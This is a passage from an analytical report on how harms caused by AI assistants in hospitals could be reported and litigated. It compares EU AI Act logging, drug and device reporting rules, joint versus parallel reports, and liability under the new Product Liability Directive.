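They suggest that the report itself should contain the version, non-sensitive settings, basic facts about the tools and a redacted log. Companies would keep the full logs and provide them to investigators on request, and in serious cases would also give investigators access to the model. The model's written reasoning is useful but doesn't always reflect how it reached its answer. The list is built around the agent and its tools, so it could easily miss the pharmacy check, which was never connected to the assistant. Investigators would need to ask the hospital what other safeguards it normally used.

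Logs may be deleted before a slow harm is discovered. Ezell and colleagues noted in 2025 that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and that both Anthropic and OpenAI offered some customers agreements under which they stored nothing. Hospitals have good reason to want such an agreement because their requests contain patients' data. The AI Act will require providers and deployers of high-risk systems to keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months. Logs kept for only that long would still be available after a bleed that occurred within a week, but not when the hospital in the earlier example discovered its missed tumour after a year.

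### The objection that EU rules assume one system and one cause

*EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) argues that the Commission's draft guidance assumes a single system, a single occurrence and a simple link between one cause and one harm. It gives the example of fuel prices in Germany, which rose when sellers' pricing algorithms began reacting to each other, although nobody had agreed to raise them. The paper argues that the guidance should cover interactions between systems and cumulative harm, and should give users, researchers and whistleblowers a way to report.

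The criticism is partly too strong, because the draft's but-for test already allows several causes and nothing in Article 73 requires an AI system to be the only one. The test fails in a narrower set of cases, where each of several systems was enough to cause the harm alone, or where every system worked as its maker intended and the harm came from the combination. The fuel example, which is of the second kind, would also fall outside Article 73 because fuel pricing isn't a listed high-risk use and higher prices aren't clearly a listed harm.

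*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2026), a report for the Australian government, reaches a similar conclusion about organisations whose agents interact. Agents that are safe individually can fail together, and any one organisation's controls may not cover the failure. Even within a single organisation, the reasoning behind a decision can be spread over several agents' records. In such cases, each organisation would have to report an unexplained harm involving its system, without first finding a malfunction of its own.

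### What drug and device reports already do

Drug regulators face the same problem whenever a patient takes several medicines. In E2B(R3), the international format for electronic drug reports, the reporter lists every relevant drug and gives each one a role. A *suspect* drug may have caused the reaction, *interacting* drugs may have caused it together, and a *concomitant* drug was simply in use at the time. Another role covers a drug that the patient didn't receive, which can matter after a medication error. The reporter doesn't have to divide responsibility into percentages. A drug report about the hospital's patient would label warfarin and co-trimoxazole as interacting, and his other tablets as concomitant.

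An AI report could treat software the same way, listing the model and its version, the integrator's product, and the pharmacy program with a note that its check was off. Such a list would matter most when several products run on the same model. If five hospital assistants from different companies miss the same interaction, an authority can spot the common fault only if the reports name the model. However, the labels depend on the reporter's opinion, and analysts who count only suspect products will overlook one that a reporter wrongly called concomitant. A hospital may also not know which model its assistant uses, in which case the integrator would have to add it.

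Device rules divide reporting duties among the parties instead of labelling the products. In the United States, both hospitals and importers must report. Importers have 30 days to report deaths and serious injuries to the FDA and the manufacturer, and they report malfunctions to the manufacturer. The manufacturer must investigate and try to supply any information the hospital or importer left out. A manufacturer that receives a report about another company's device must forward the information to the FDA and explain that it didn't make the device.

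EU device law has another useful safeguard for cases where a manufacturer assumes someone else will report. When a doctor or patient reports a suspected serious incident directly to an authority, the authority informs the manufacturer, which must then either file a report or explain why none is due.

These duties were designed for finished products. A company that supplies a general-purpose model to a device maker generally has no separate duty to report under them, so it depends on the device maker to pass on what the hospital reported. AI reporting probably needs both drug-style labels, so that reports identify the model, and device-style duties, so that someone files them.

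### Joint and parallel reports

In a joint report, the three organisations would submit one agreed account. The authority would get a single file and a fuller explanation, but would have to wait for the slowest party. The parties' lawyers would also negotiate over every sentence about cause, and might remove the disagreements that an investigator most needs to see.

With parallel reports, each party sends its own facts directly to an authority. The hospital describes the patient and its pharmacy settings, the integrator describes its instructions and logs, and the developer describes its model's behaviour. No party has to wait for another, and if one stays silent, the authority can still receive the others' evidence. Parties are also less tempted to assume that someone else will report, as long as one party's report doesn't legally excuse the others from reporting.

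The most practical objection is that a careless count could treat three reports of one bleed as three bleeds. In 2025, US road-safety regulators mostly stopped requiring several companies to report the same crash. Drug reports use a worldwide case number to handle duplicates, and later senders keep that number when they pass on or update a case. A hospital could create such a number when it first contacts the integrator, and the integrator could pass it to the model developer.

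Secrecy is a harder problem. The integrator may regard its instructions as a trade secret, the developer won't want customers to read its internal records, and the hospital has to protect its patient's privacy. Separate submissions help because each party can give confidential material to the authority without showing it to the others. The authority then needs enough technical staff to work out what happened from the combined submissions.

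The best compromise seems to be for the integrator to send a quick first notice about the product as a whole, and for each party then to file a separate factual report under the same case number. This would create extra work for hospitals, so their form should be short. It also would not resolve the objection about liability, since each party's report could help a patient sue the others.

### Liability under the new Product Liability Directive

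The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product. A manufacturer is liable for injuries its defective product causes, even without negligence. The maker of a defective component is also liable if the manufacturer built it into the product and it made the product defective. A model developer could well count as a component maker, but courts haven't settled this yet. The hospital isn't a manufacturer, so a claim against it would normally depend on national rules on medical negligence.

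The patient still has to prove the defect, the injury and the causal link, but three presumptions can help:

- If a company fails to disclose evidence that a court has ordered it to disclose, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- If the product was defective and the injury is of a kind typically consistent with that defect, the court presumes the causal link. A bleed after a missing warfarin warning seems to fit.
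- If technical or scientific complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court presumes the defect, the causal link or both, provided that the patient shows that what the court is to presume is likely.

The company can rebut all three. In the hospital case, each company would probably try to do so by blaming the other. The directive gives a component maker a specific defence if the product's defect is attributable to the product's design, or to instructions that the product's manufacturer gave the component maker. The developer would rely on the integrator's decision to suppress warnings, and the integrator would reply that the model would have missed this case anyway.

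If both companies are liable, the patient can recover the full amount from either, and they divide the cost afterwards. The hospital's fault doesn't reduce what the companies owe him. Under compensation law, an injured person's claim can therefore also go ahead before anyone has settled the shares.

The directive gives companies some reason to fear causal-link reports, because a company that files one concedes much of what the patient needs to show. A company that reports that the assistant gave no warning and that the patient bled concedes only facts he could often obtain through a disclosure order anyway. For products already on the market before the new rules applied, the patient has to rely on the 1985 directive, which doesn't contain these presumptions.
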